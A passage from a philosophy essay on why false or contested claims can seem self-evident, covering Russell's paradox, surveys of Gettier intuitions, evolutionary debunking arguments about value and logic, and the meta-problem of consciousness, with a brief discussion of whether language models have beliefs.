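Each of these accounts must deal with claims that seem evident but are false. The best-known example is *naive comprehension*, the principle that for every condition, there is a set, or collection, containing exactly the things that meet it. The condition of being a planet that orbits the Sun gives a set with eight members, and the condition of being a unicorn gives a set with none.

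In 1901, Bertrand Russell found that it leads to a contradiction. Some sets are not members of themselves. The set of planets, for instance, is not a planet. So consider the condition of not being a member of itself:

1. By naive comprehension, there is a set *R* that contains exactly the things that are not members of themselves.
2. So for anything *x*, *x* is a member of *R* if and only if *x* is not a member of *x*.
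3. *R* is itself a thing, so we can put *R* in place of *x*. *R* is a member of *R* if and only if *R* is not a member of *R*.

*R* is a member of itself if and only if it isn't. No such set can exist, so the principle is false.

Russell's discovery ruined the system in which Gottlob Frege had tried to derive arithmetic from logic. According to Frege's Basic Law V, two concepts have the same extension (roughly, the same set of instances) if and only if exactly the same things fall under both. Frege also assumed that every concept has an extension. Russell's reasoning then works for extensions much as it does for sets. Let *r* be the extension of the concept "is the extension of some concept that it does not fall under". If *r* falls under this concept, then *r* is the extension of some concept that *r* does not fall under. By Law V, the same things fall under both concepts, so *r* does not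 fall under the first one either. If *r* does not fall under the first concept, it meets the condition for falling under it.

Russell wrote to Frege in June 1902, when the second volume of Frege's work was at the printer. Frege added an appendix admitting the problem and proposing a repair, which later logicians showed was inadequate. Frege also wrote that Law V had never seemed to him as self-evident as his other axioms.

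Naive comprehension can still seem true after it has been proved false, as Bealer reports it does to him. Chudnoff says the same of the claim that there is a set of all the ordinals, the numbers that mark positions in finite and infinite sequences. He knows that this claim also leads to contradiction, and he feels no inclination to believe it.

Neither philosopher thinks this refutes his view, because neither claims that intuition is infallible. Bealer himself cites the paradoxes as proof that it is not. He can say that naive comprehension fails his test of stability, since anyone who considered enough conditions would eventually come to *R*. He also suggests that greater intelligence might correct such intuitions directly. It may seem to some people that there could be a barber who shaves all and only those who don't shave themselves. A more intelligent person might see immediately that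 there couldn't, because such a barber would shave himself if and only if he didn't.

Bengson says that intuitions are trustworthy to the extent that they are clear and formed in good conditions, which include mastery of the concepts, careful attention, freedom from bias and a desire for the truth. Frege seems to have met these conditions as well as anyone in 1893, when he published the first volume. But his hesitation about Law V supports Bengson's view, since a clear intuition should have left less room for doubt.

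Still, something other than truth must explain why naive comprehension seems true. It may seem true because it works for nearly every condition people ordinarily think of, which would make it much like the heuristics described earlier. Modern set theory keeps a similar principle, that a condition always picks out a set *from among the members of a set we already have*. If a false principle can seem evident because it usually works, some true principles might seem evident for the same reason.

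### Competent speakers who disagree

Tonk and naive comprehension show that a claim or an inference could be compelling without being correct. Williamson instead describes people who fully understand a truth but do not accept it. He argues against what *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* calls a *strict understanding-assent link*, the view that, necessarily, a person understands certain claims if and only if they accept them.

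In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Williamson imagines two people, Peter and Stephen, who don't accept the sentence "every vixen is a vixen", which seems obviously true. Peter rejects it because he thinks "every vixen" implies that there is at least one vixen, and he has come to believe a strange theory that there are none. Stephen doesn't accept it because he thinks that some creatures are borderline cases of a vixen, and that a general statement with borderline cases is not quite true.

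Peter and Stephen are probably wrong, but their mistakes don't seem to come from misunderstanding English. They use "every" and "vixen" as other people do in nearly all conversations, and they can explain their reasons to those who disagree. An observer who wanted to correct them would argue about logic or zoology rather than the meanings of the words.

There is a real case involving *modus ponens*, the rule that allows us to infer *C* from *A* together with "if *A*, then *C*". In 1985, the logician Vann McGee proposed a counterexample based on the American presidential election of 1980. Opinion polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. Consider this argument:

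1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
2. A Republican will win.
3. So if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.

The first premise seems certain, because Reagan and Anderson were the only Republicans with any chance of winning, and the second was likely. Yet the conclusion seems wrong, since Carter was much more likely than Anderson to win if Reagan lost.

Suppose, for illustration, that Reagan had a 70% chance of winning, Carter 29% and Anderson 1%. The second premise has a probability of 71%. If Reagan loses, Anderson's chance of winning is 1 in 30, or about 3%. But if the argument is valid and its first premise is certain, its conclusion must be at least as probable as the second premise, so at least 71%. Williamson can answer that the conclusion does have that probability, and only seems improbable because people judge conditionals by a heuristic. Whether or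 not Williamson is right, McGee plainly understands the word "if".

Boghossian defends a link between understanding and acceptance by distinguishing what is compelling on its own from what is compelling all things considered. Peter and Stephen might still feel the appeal of "every vixen is a vixen" but not accept it because of their theories. Williamson grants that this can happen, just as a prisoner in handcuffs may still be disposed to hit out. But he thinks that after years of following a theory, an expert could lose the disposition to accept the sentence yet still understand it.

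Boghossian's reply seems to fit most real dissenters. McGee's example would probably not have been worth publishing if *modus ponens* had not seemed right to him and his readers. McGee objects only to cases in which one conditional sits inside another, so a defender could limit the required inferences to simpler ones. But a strict link requires that no one could lose the disposition entirely without losing understanding, which is hard to show.

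Explaining why a claim seems true doesn't require such a strict link. If learning "every" normally disposes people to accept "every vixen is a vixen", that is enough to explain why nearly everyone finds it obvious. But if the link holds only normally, someone could understand a claim and still reject it, so defenders could not dismiss every dissenter as confused.

### Surveys of philosophical intuitions

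If understanding a claim makes its truth evident, people who understand it should mostly agree. Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich presented evidence that they don't in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (2001). They gave American university students a story resembling Gettier's. Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for years, so Bob thinks she drives an American car. He doesn't know that the Buick was stolen and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it.

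| Students' background | Number | "Really knows" |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 66 | 26% |
| East Asian | 23 | 57% |
| Indian subcontinent | 23 | 61% |

Many philosophers took this result seriously because it suggested that the verdict they had relied on since 1963 might reflect the culture they grew up in. But two of the groups were small. With 23 people, a result of 57% is compatible with a true figure from about 36% to 77%.

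Later researchers could not reproduce the difference. In 2013, Jennifer Nagel and her colleagues found no sign that ethnicity affected verdicts about such stories. In 2015, Hamid Seyedsayamdost repeated the original test and did not find the difference, and neither did Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan in a separate replication.

In a larger study, *Gettier Across Cultures* (2017), Edouard Machery, Stich and their colleagues reported that people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States all tended to deny knowledge in some cases of justified true belief. They suggested that everyone may share a core set of ideas about knowledge, possibly innate. This was a notable change for Stich, who had helped to write the 2001 paper. A companion study covered 24 sites in 23 countries, in 17 languages, and again found that many people denied knowledge in such cases.

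In a replication by Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) with 4,724 people in 19 regions, participants were 1.86 times more likely to credit someone with knowledge in an ordinary case than in a Gettier case. The difference varied by story and was smallest in one about a counterfeit object. So the tendency appears to be widespread, but many people who presumably know what "know" means do not share the verdict that the person in a Gettier case lacks knowledge. Some of them may be taking "know" loosely, as when a fan says after a match, "I knew we'd win."

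Researchers still disagree about how much philosophical intuitions differ across demographic groups. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* (2019), Joshua Knobe cited 30 studies in which a surprising pattern found in one group also appeared in others. Stich and Machery replied in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition* (2023) that Knobe's account was radically misleading because many other studies had found differences.

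One difference that has held up fairly well concerns names. In a hypothetical case, a speaker has heard only that Gödel proved a famous theorem, but Gödel actually stole the proof from a man called Schmidt. Americans have tended to say more often than East Asian participants that the speaker using the name "Gödel" is talking about the thief.

Some of the dispute arises because researchers count different things. Suppose 80% of one group and 60% of another say that a person knows something in an ordinary case, and 50% and 30% say so when the person is right by luck. The pattern is the same, since luck lowers the figure by 30 points in both groups, but the groups still differ by 20 points about the lucky person. Knobe is mainly interested in whether the pattern recurs. How many people accept a claim matters more for deciding whether understanding it leads them to accept it.

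### Why agreement is not enough

Disagreement in these surveys doesn't refute Peacocke, who can expect agreement about "and" without expecting it about Bob's knowledge. Nor does it refute Bealer or Bengson, since people who answer a short questionnaire may lack full understanding or may not be thinking carefully. This defense is fair, but if disagreement never counts against a theory because the people who disagree might have misunderstood, then agreement provides little support for it.

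Another weakness of agreement as evidence is that a shared bias would also produce it. Nearly everyone in modern industrial societies sees the equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion as unequal, and most people give the same wrong answer to the Monty Hall problem. If 90% of people accept a claim, and we would equally expect that figure whether they saw that the claim was true or followed a misleading heuristic, the figure doesn't help us tell which they did. Showing that the heuristic is universal, or even innate, would not make their agreement better evidence, because people can all inherit the same mistake.

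It would be more useful to know how agreement changes as people learn more and think longer. People who work through the Monty Hall problem tend to give up the answer they first agreed on. Mathematicians who studied sets carefully came to agree that naive comprehension was false. By contrast, after more than sixty years of arguing about Gettier's cases, most philosophers still think that Smith lacks knowledge. We should expect this lasting agreement on Bealer's account if the verdict is true, and it is probably better evidence than a survey of first reactions. But philosophers teach and hire one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments would be.

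## When explaining a belief gives a reason to doubt it

Learning why philosophers agree about Gettier's cases need not make anyone less sure of the verdict, because even beliefs held for excellent reasons have causes. A *debunking argument* is an argument that a belief loses its support because of where it came from. Korman's *Debunking arguments* lists targets including color, free will, logic, mathematics, religion and time.

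Clarke-Doane's *Debunking Arguments* gives an example that separates three things that are easy to confuse: explaining a belief, removing its support, and showing that it is false. Suppose a man tells Ann about a new species of bird, and she believes him. Knowing that she believes it because he told her gives her no reason to give up the belief. Then she learns that he is a pathological liar who would have told her the story whether or not it was true. Her belief has now lost its support, but the species may still exist. To conclude that it doesn't, she would need other evidence, such as a thorough survey that finds no such bird on the island where he said it lives.

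People who say "you just believe that because..." often treat the first result as if it were the second or third. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing, from memory, that a friend's baby is a boy. The memory causes his belief, but it is also his grounds for it.

### From a cause to a loss of support

The argument against Ann's belief has three premises:

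1. Ann believes in the species only because the man told her about it.
2. He would have told her about it whether or not it existed.
3. A belief loses its support when the person learns that it comes only from a process that would have produced it whether or not it was true.
4. So Ann's belief has lost its support.

Premise 1 just names a cause. It would still be true if the man were a careful ornithologist, but premise 2 would then be false and the argument would fail. The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 2, which premise 3 connects to the conclusion. The word "only" also matters, because Ann could keep her belief if she had photographed the bird herself. Egeland (2022), in *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation*, similarly holds that debunking arguments generally have a simple, valid form, and that the truth of their premises depends on the particular causal story.

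None of the premises is about which birds live on the island, so the conclusion can't be about that either. An argument that the species doesn't exist would need another premise, perhaps that unknown birds are so rare that we should disbelieve in any particular one until there is evidence for it.

### What a seeming does to the odds

The second premise comes in degrees, and probability theory shows how much each degree matters. A claim's seeming true multiplies the odds in its favor, as a speaker's assertion does, by this ratio:

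P(it seems true, if it is true) / P(it seems true, if it is false)

| Seems true if true | Seems true if false | Ratio | A claim that started at 50% | A claim that started at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 75% | 43% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1/3 | 25% | 8% |

In the first row, the claim's seeming true triples its odds, so even odds become 3 to 1. In the second, the claim would seem true with probability 0.9 whether or not it was true, so the odds don't change. Someone who relied on the first row and then learns that the second is correct should lower their confidence from 75% back to 50%. A successful debunking argument removes only the confidence that the seeming had added.

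The fact that a claim seems true counts *against* it only in the third row, where false claims are more likely than true ones to seem true. Ann would be in that position if the man took care never to say anything true. His story would then be evidence that the bird doesn't exist.

Psychological explanations are rarely certain, so they often remove only part of the support a claim gets from seeming true. Suppose that before considering how a claim seems, a person thinks the first and second rows are equally likely to be right, whether or not the claim is true. The chance that the claim would seem true if it were false is then the average of 0.3 and 0.9, which is 0.6. The chance that it would seem true if it were true is 0.9, so the ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and a claim that started at 50% rises to 60%.

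### Claims that could not have been false

These calculations require the probability that the claim would seem true if it were false. This makes sense for the bird, since we can imagine the island without it and ask what the man would have said. It is much less clear what to imagine for "seventeen is a prime number". If that is true, it could not have been false, so there is no possible situation in which seventeen has a smaller divisor greater than one and people still call it prime.

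Philosophers call a belief *sensitive* if the person would not have held it, using the same method, had it been false. On the standard theory of such conditionals, a conditional is automatically true if its "if" clause is impossible. So it is true that if seventeen had not been prime, nobody would have thought it was, and also true that everybody still would have. Any belief in a necessary truth therefore counts as sensitive, even one formed by tossing a coin.

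We could instead apply the test to impossible situations, but Clarke-Doane points out that nearly every belief in a necessary truth then seems to fail it. For example, most people assume that atoms arranged in the shape of a chair make up a chair. If they didn't, everything would look the same and people would still believe in chairs. The philosopher Hartry Field has said much the same about mathematics. If nearly all such beliefs fail the test, failing it gives no special reason to doubt any one of them.

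One way to avoid this difficulty is to consider many claims instead of one, as the logic student does when she counts how often her insights are right. Suppose she reads 20 true statements and 20 false ones, and 18 of the true ones and 6 of the false ones seem true to her. The proportions are again 0.9 and 0.3, and 75% of the statements that seem true to her (18 of 24) are true. This method doesn't require anyone to imagine a truth of logic being false, but it works only where there is another way to tell which statements are true.

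### Whether one could easily have believed otherwise

Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019), in *Modal Security*, also consider a different test, whether a belief is *safe*. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have formed a false belief on the same question, or a similar enough one, by the same method. When the truth could not have been different, the person could be wrong on the same question only by believing the opposite. So for conceptual claims, the test is largely whether the person could easily have believed otherwise.

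Suppose someone learns that a pill caused one of their beliefs, and that the pill unpredictably produces either that belief or its opposite. The belief is unsafe because they could easily have formed the opposite one, so they should stop relying on it, even if it is about a prime number.

Cases like Jan's show why it matters how a method would answer similar questions. Jan uses a computer to find out which numbers are prime, and learns that it was stuck on "prime" while he was checking the last ten. All ten are in fact prime and could not have been otherwise, and the stuck computer could not easily have given a different answer. Yet Jan clearly shouldn't go on trusting its answers, because he could easily have entered a number that isn't prime, such as 91 (7 times 13), and the computer would have called that prime too.

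Clarke-Doane and Baras defend *Modal Security*, the principle that evidence can remove a belief's support without being evidence that the belief is false only if it gives a reason to doubt that the belief is safe or sensitive. Critics have looked for a case in which support disappears although neither the truths nor the beliefs could have been different. In one, Aya learns that her list of primes came from a random number generator, but the generator gives her the same correct answers in every possible world. Clarke-Doane and Baras reply that this is barely imaginable, because a device that could not have produced a wrong answer hardly counts as random, and if it could have produced one, her beliefs were unsafe.

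That seems a fair answer about Aya, though it relies on judgments about what counts as the same method or a similar question. Clarke-Doane and Baras admit they have no general account of either. In *Anti-Luck Epistemologies and Necessary Truths*, Roland and Cogburn argue that safety, like sensitivity, makes knowledge of necessary truths too easy, and they doubt that two well-known repairs succeed.

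### An evolutionary argument about value

The best-known debunking argument about necessary truths is about value. Street (2006) uses it in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* to argue against *realism*, the view that some things are good or bad, or right or wrong, independently of all our attitudes.

She starts from the fact that people in most times and places share some basic judgments, such as that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that someone's help is a reason to help them in return. People could in principle have thought that strangers come first, or that a favor is a reason to harm whoever did it. One explanation of why they don't is natural selection, since creatures with those attitudes would have left fewer descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help others who have groomed them or shared food with them.

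Street thinks that selection shaped simple feelings about what a situation calls for, and that people's considered judgments grew out of these. She doesn't claim that anyone inherits a judgment such as the belief that favors deserve a return. If humans had evolved more like lions, she suggests, a male might feel that circumstances called for killing another male's young, and human morality would look very different. She calls the evolutionary details speculative and says her conclusion depends on their being roughly right.

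A realist has to say whether these evolutionary pressures had anything to do with the truth about value. If they didn't, Street compares our situation to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which might arrive, but only by luck. The realist may answer that people have since corrected their value judgments by reasoning. Street replies that people can assess a value judgment only by relying on others, so if evolution distorted most of them, the corrections rely on distorted judgments too.

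Another possibility is that evolutionary pressures did lead our ancestors toward the truth, because recognizing what they had reason to do helped them. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks there is a better one. A tendency to return favors may have spread because it led to useful cooperation, just as people pull their hands away from hot surfaces because the reflex protects them. This explanation is simpler, since it doesn't require independent truths about value, and it better explains why people make the particular judgments they do.

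Either way, Street argues, realism faces a serious problem. She regards widespread error in people's value judgments as far-fetched, so she gives up realism rather than conclude that the judgments are false or even unsupported. She holds that truths about value depend on our attitudes. Clarke-Doane objects that we don't reason this way elsewhere. When Ann discovers that her informant is a liar, she stops believing in the bird, and it doesn't occur to her that facts about birds depend on what people think.

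### A reply, and what it assumes

Clarke-Doane's main reply is that the beliefs may be safe, meaning that people could not easily have been wrong. Particular judgments pose little difficulty, because if Hitler had not been wicked, he would have acted differently and people would have judged him differently. The harder case is basic principles, such as that promises create obligations. Most realists think that these are necessary if true, and the evolutionary explanation gives no reason to think otherwise. It also gives no reason to think that people could easily have rejected them. If anything, it suggests that selection made people bound to accept them. But if the principles could not have been false and people could not easily have rejected them, then people could not easily have been wrong, and stronger evolutionary pressure makes the beliefs appear safer.

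Korman and Locke (2023), in *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, show that this reasoning starts from a moral belief. To argue that his belief about promises is safe, a man called Dan has to assume that promises necessarily create obligations. If the evolutionary story removes the support for Dan's moral beliefs, it removes the support for that assumption, and so for his claim that they are safe. Clarke-Doane could require that debunking evidence give a positive reason to think a belief *unsafe*, which the evolutionary story does not. Korman and Locke answer that this stronger requirement has counterexamples, and that cases like the pill don't support it over the weaker one.

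Their objection seems right. Suppose that before Russell found the contradiction in naive comprehension, everyone had been born with an irresistible tendency to accept this principle about sets. They could have argued that the principle is necessary if true and that they could not easily have rejected it, so they could not easily have been wrong. That argument would have sounded just as good as the one about promises. So the fact that people were bound to find a claim obvious is not, by itself, evidence that it is true. This doesn't show that Street's evolutionary story debunks anything, but it does mean that realists need some support for their moral beliefs other than the beliefs' stability.

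Many realists accept that they have to start from some moral claim. *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments* (Korman and Locke, 2020) lists more than a dozen philosophers who have defended replies of this kind. *Darwin and moral realism* (Skarsaune, 2011) considers both the possibility that such a claim is true and the possibility that it is false, instead of assuming it. If pleasure is usually good, for example, then evolution led people toward roughly the right values, even though it selected for survival. If pleasure is not usually good, then evolution misled people, and a realist should accept that. Skarsaune concludes that Street's dilemma adds nothing to the doubts a realist already had about whether the claim is true. This helps realists who already had good grounds for the claim, but it doesn't give grounds to those who had none.

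### Explaining how a question arises

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends a different use for psychological explanations. In *Righting a Wrong Question*, on the site Read the Sequences, he suggests replacing "Do I have free will?" with "Why do I think I have free will?" The second question must have an answer even if the first is confused, because the belief exists and something caused it.

Whether explaining a belief gives a reason to doubt it depends partly on whether the explanation includes the thing believed in. Yudkowsky believes he is wearing socks partly because light reflects off them into his eyes. When someone sees a mirage, the explanation doesn't involve a lake, so the belief in the lake is "explained away". He doesn't accept "I believe in free will because I have it" unless someone can also describe, in steps that are not themselves puzzling, how a person detects free will.

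In *Dissolving the Question*, on the same site, Yudkowsky applies the method to the old puzzle of whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it. Two people may agree that the air vibrates and that nobody hears anything, yet still feel that they disagree. Yudkowsky pictures a simple network in the mind, with a central unit for "sound" connected to outer units for features such as vibration and hearing. The central unit is a useful shortcut because these features usually occur together. In the forest there is vibration without hearing, so the central unit stays unsettled even though every outer unit is settled, and this feels like a further question about the tree.

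The network only illustrates the kind of explanation he wants, an account of *how* the mind produces the puzzle. He cites no evidence that brains work this way. He scorns the idea that belief in free will evolved because it made hunter-gatherers more optimistic. Even if that were true, it would only give a reason for the illusion to exist, without describing the thought process that creates it. By this standard, Street's account of why people value their children is also incomplete.

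Yudkowsky warns that any leftover puzzlement means the work is unfinished. This is good advice for anyone who has refuted a claim and wants to stop there. The proof that switching doors is better in the Monty Hall problem, for example, doesn't explain why many people are still drawn to even odds. But the warning is too strong as a general rule. The lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion would probably still look unequal to a scientist who knew everything about the visual system. Yudkowsky's warning is about the feeling that a question is still open, which is different from a visual illusion, but that feeling might also outlast a full explanation, out of habit.

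A lack of puzzlement isn't a reliable sign that an explanation is complete, either. Yudkowsky admits that people can believe they have finished when they haven't, and the experiments on jargon suggest that this happens easily. It is probably best to treat leftover puzzlement as a reason to look for a missing step, and to judge the explanation by what it predicts.

### When two explanations compete

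Margolis and Laurence's argument about truth by meaning had already raised a further problem, which is that a complete psychological explanation may be compatible with the face-value account. A debunking argument then has to show that the psychological explanation leaves no work for the truth to do. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, set out two conditions for this in a discussion of whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have minds:

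- **Competition:** accepting the debunking explanation requires rejecting the other one.
- **Better explanation:** the debunking explanation is the better of the two, for example because it is simpler.

Many people who talk to language models come to think that the models reason or have beliefs. A common response is that a model only multiplies matrices, or only predicts the next word or part of a word. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that this response meets the first condition. A neuroscientist could describe a person's behavior entirely in terms of brain cells, and few people would infer that the person has no beliefs. Predicting the next word may also require reasoning. To complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model might have to work out what follows.

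They think the explanations do plausibly compete when a model reports conscious experiences. Its training text contains many such reports by people, so it could produce similar ones without having any experiences. The reports might be about as likely whether or not the model is conscious, in which case they would be weak evidence. This is another example of the second result, because the model could still be conscious.

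The second condition is also harder to meet than it looks, because simplicity decides between two explanations only when they are otherwise equally good. Suppose a model correctly predicts where a character in a story will look for a hidden object. One explanation is that the model can represent what other people believe, in which case it should do well on related stories too. Another is that it multiplies matrices. This is simpler, but it would be just as true if the model had failed, so it predicts neither success nor failure. The claim that the model has merely picked up superficial patterns does predict failures on unfamiliar stories, but that is a third explanation and needs its own evidence.

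The same two conditions apply to conceptual claims. If people use "bachelor" and "unmarried" together because of what "bachelor" means, then explaining the intuition by that habit doesn't compete with the face-value account, which says the claim seems true because it is true. In the Monty Hall problem, the two kinds of explanation do compete, because the habit of dividing the chances equally leads to a wrong answer, and the face-value account can't explain why a wrong answer seems right.

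### Logic and arithmetic

Some philosophers who debunk moral beliefs think that the same kind of argument doesn't work against arithmetic. Richard Joyce argues that we can't explain how believing that 1 + 1 = 2 helped our ancestors without assuming that the belief is true. For example, if one lion is waiting to the left of some bushes and another to the right, a creature that thinks one and one make zero may walk out and get eaten.

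Clarke-Doane replies that this explanation is about lions, not numbers. We can say that there is exactly one lion on the left without mentioning numbers: there is a lion on the left, and every lion on the left is that same lion. Logic alone then guarantees that if there is exactly one lion on each side, and no lion is on both, there is one lion and a different lion, and no others on either side. This is enough to explain why the creature gets eaten. Clarke-Doane concedes that a general explanation, one that covers more than lions, may need a stronger logic, and that our knowledge of this logic is often thought to be as mysterious as our knowledge of arithmetic.

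Truths of logic follow from every statement, so any explanation of why people believe them implies that they are true. Joyce's defense would therefore automatically protect beliefs about logic from doubt. Clarke-Doane thinks this is too easy, because it does not explain how people came to have correct beliefs about logic rather than mistaken ones.

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed an answer in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). If some connection in the world is stable and matters for survival, creatures that find it self-evident have an advantage over creatures that have to learn it. Selection might therefore have made certain connections seem self-evident because they hold. Nozick noted that a connection need only hold closely enough to give this advantage. Euclid's geometry may seem obvious because it is very nearly right about the spaces people move in, although physicists have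 found that space is not exactly Euclidean. He thought something similar might be true of logic.

This explanation includes facts about the world, so it gives self-evidence some connection with truth. But it gives reason to think only that what seems self-evident is approximately true under ordinary conditions, not that it holds everywhere or could not have been otherwise.

Frege would have considered all of this irrelevant to logic. In the foreword to the first volume of his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), he distinguished a claim's being true from people's taking it to be true. Psychology can discover laws about what people take to be true, but the laws of logic are about what is true, and they would not change if people began to think differently. He considered the suggestion that we have to accept that everything is identical to itself because we can't think without accepting it. He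 neither accepted nor rejected this, but remarked that it would give a reason for our taking the law to be true, not for its being true.

His distinction rules out inferring that a belief is false directly from what caused it, but it doesn't block a debunking argument, which concerns only whether we still have a reason to believe the claim.

In *The Last Word* (1997), Thomas Nagel replies to the explanation that we trust simple logical inferences only because evolution gave us brains that find them compelling. Anyone who argues for this explanation has to draw conclusions from evidence using the same kinds of inference. If the explanation gave us reason to distrust those inferences, it would give us equal reason to distrust the argument for it. Nagel thinks that we therefore can't judge all our reasoning to be unreliable from a standpoint that doesn't depend on it. He makes the same point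 against Nozick's more favorable account, because we would have to trust our reasoning before we could use evolutionary theory to support it.

A skeptic might say that the argument uses logic only to show that logic defeats itself. But it takes another inference to conclude that a view must be wrong in some way because it defeats itself. Nagel's reply is convincing for inferences we can't avoid, such as inferring "it is raining" from "it is raining and it is cold".

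An explanation can hardly be used to reject a belief it relies on, but this protects fewer claims than one might hope. We can explain why Euclid's geometry seems obvious without relying on its being exactly true, and we can explain the appeal of even odds in the Monty Hall problem even though we can calculate that they are wrong. Street's account of value uses assumptions about evidence and explanation, but none about what we owe our children. Arithmetic is an intermediate case. Evolutionary biologists calculate constantly, so they can hardly use their results to reject arithmetic, though Clarke-Doane's example suggests that logic could replace at least some of the calculation.

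Even for the simplest inferences, Nagel's reply shows only that we can't coherently argue ourselves out of them. By Frege's own distinction, this doesn't show that they are correct. Psychologists can also still explain why people find them compelling.

Frege drew the distinction in the same book that contains Basic Law V, the axiom that Russell refuted. Nagel's reply would not have protected the axiom, since a psychologist could explain its appeal without assuming it was true. But to refute it, Russell had to rely on much simpler steps, such as the inference that what holds of everything holds of *R*.

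## Why consciousness seems to resist physical explanation

Russell refuted Frege's axiom by deriving a contradiction from it. Nobody has a comparable proof for or against the claim that a physical duplicate of a person could lack conscious experience. Much of the work on this claim therefore tries to explain why it seems true. No other conceptual claim has attracted such detailed psychological explanations.

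"Conscious experience" has a narrow meaning in this debate. A state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as when a person feels pain or sees a red square. A person's belief that Paris is in France is not conscious in this sense while they are thinking about something else.

### Zombies and Mary

Philosophers use the word *zombie* for a creature that matches a living person atom for atom but feels nothing. It behaves just like anyone else, wincing when it stubs its toe and saying that the toe hurts. If such a creature seems possible, then the physical facts about a person do not seem to settle whether that person has experiences.

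The philosopher Frank Jackson described the other famous case in 1982. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about color vision but has spent her life in a black and white room. When she leaves and sees a red rose, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, what she learns does not seem to be one of them.

Many philosophers find these cases intuitively compelling but reject the conclusions. They may say, for example, that Mary has only gained a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew, just as someone who knows that a glass contains water may later learn that it contains H₂O. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) reports a survey of professional philosophers in which 36% said that zombies are conceivable but not really possible, and another 16% said that they are not conceivable. In the same survey,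 56% accepted that the mind is physical and 27% rejected this view.

### The meta-problem

David Chalmers distinguishes the "easy" problems of consciousness from the hard one. The easy problems are to explain what the mind does, such as learning, remembering and reporting what it perceives. Scientists know in principle how to solve these, by finding a mechanism that performs each function. The *hard problem* is to explain why any of this activity comes with experience.

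The *meta-problem* is to explain why people think there is a hard problem. When someone says "I can't see how consciousness could be physical", the remark is behavior, and scientists should be able to explain it as they explain other behavior. Chalmers calls the dispositions behind such remarks *problem intuitions*. They include the sense that consciousness is not physical, that explaining behavior leaves consciousness unexplained, that Mary learns something, and that zombies are possible.

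Chalmers requires an answer to be *topic-neutral*, so it must not mention consciousness or related notions such as awareness and subjectivity. A face-value account, by contrast, says that consciousness seems mysterious because it is mysterious and people notice this. That may be true, but the account can't be complete until someone explains consciousness, and it begs the question against *illusionists*, who think that conscious experience only seems to exist.

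Topic-neutral explanations resemble minimal ones, but they leave open whether consciousness carries out the process they describe. Psychologists could describe that process without mentioning consciousness even if consciousness carries it out, just as a programmer can describe a chess player's reasoning as a computation without mentioning the neurons that carry it out.

### Whether such an answer would predict too much

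In *Disillusioned*, the philosopher Katalin Balog argues that no topic-neutral answer to the meta-problem could be complete. She compares the problem to explaining why someone who likes every carnation except bright red ones says "I don't want this carnation in my house". An explanation that mentioned only the flower's shape and scent would wrongly predict the same reaction to a pink one. Likewise, an explanation of why experience puzzles people must not predict that they would be equally puzzled by states that aren't experiences.

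Beliefs are a good test of explanations for why consciousness seems mysterious. People usually know what they believe without inferring it, and they can't learn about the brain processes involved through introspection. Yet beliefs don't strike people as mysterious in the way that pain does. Chalmers uses this test against one proposal after another. He suggests instead that people have a sense of *acquaintance* with their experiences, which seem to be directly present and to reveal their whole nature. Balog replies that nobody can say what this sense is without appealing to consciousness again.

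Balog also imagines yogis who can directly detect certain states of their own brains. These states feel like nothing, and the yogis admit they have no idea what the states are. She thinks the yogis' concepts would work almost exactly like our concepts of experience without causing any puzzlement, so only consciousness itself could explain the difference.

The comparison with belief is a serious problem for many proposals. The yogi example is less convincing, because it rests only on Balog's intuition that the yogis would not be puzzled. A person who kept detecting something inside themselves, and could say only that it was there again, might well start to wonder what it was. The carnation example can also be answered, since a scientist could explain the dislike of red carnations by the wavelengths they reflect, without using the word "red". Balog, who thinks that experiences are physical,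 accepts that a neural explanation is possible in principle, but objects that it would explain brain processes and not judgments as people ordinarily understand them.

### A simplified model of attention

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposes that the feeling of being aware comes from the brain's simplified model of its own attention. Attention is a complicated physical process, but the brain does not need most of the details to keep track of it, so the model leaves them out. When a person attends to an apple, the model represents only that the person is aware of the apple. People who rely on this model will sincerely report being aware, but the awareness will not seem to them like a brain process.

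Chalmers finds the idea promising but incomplete, because a model that omits physical details need not represent awareness as *non*-physical. The philosopher David Armstrong had tried to explain this step by analogy with a stage illusion, in which a cloth hides a woman's head and the audience sees her as headless. But when one spectator's head blocks our view of another's, we don't see the second spectator as headless. Similarly, people who don't know how their computers work don't usually think of the programs as non-physical. Something more is needed to explain why awareness seems non-physical, rather than just not seeming physical.

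Chalmers also doubts that attention is the process the brain models, since people believe they are aware of things they are not attending to. He would prefer to say that the brain has a simple model of perception, or of mental representation in general.

### Confidence about how things look

Andy Clark and his colleagues start with perception instead. In a passage from their 2019 paper, quoted in Closer to Truth's *Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, they describe *mid-level* states, which recode raw stimulation without fully determining what is out in the world. For example, someone who sees a tomato under colored lights may doubt that it is red but feel sure that it *looks* red. A creature that can think about its own perception can notice this difference. According to Clark and his colleagues, it will then represent its mid-level states as special and irreducible, and become puzzled by them.

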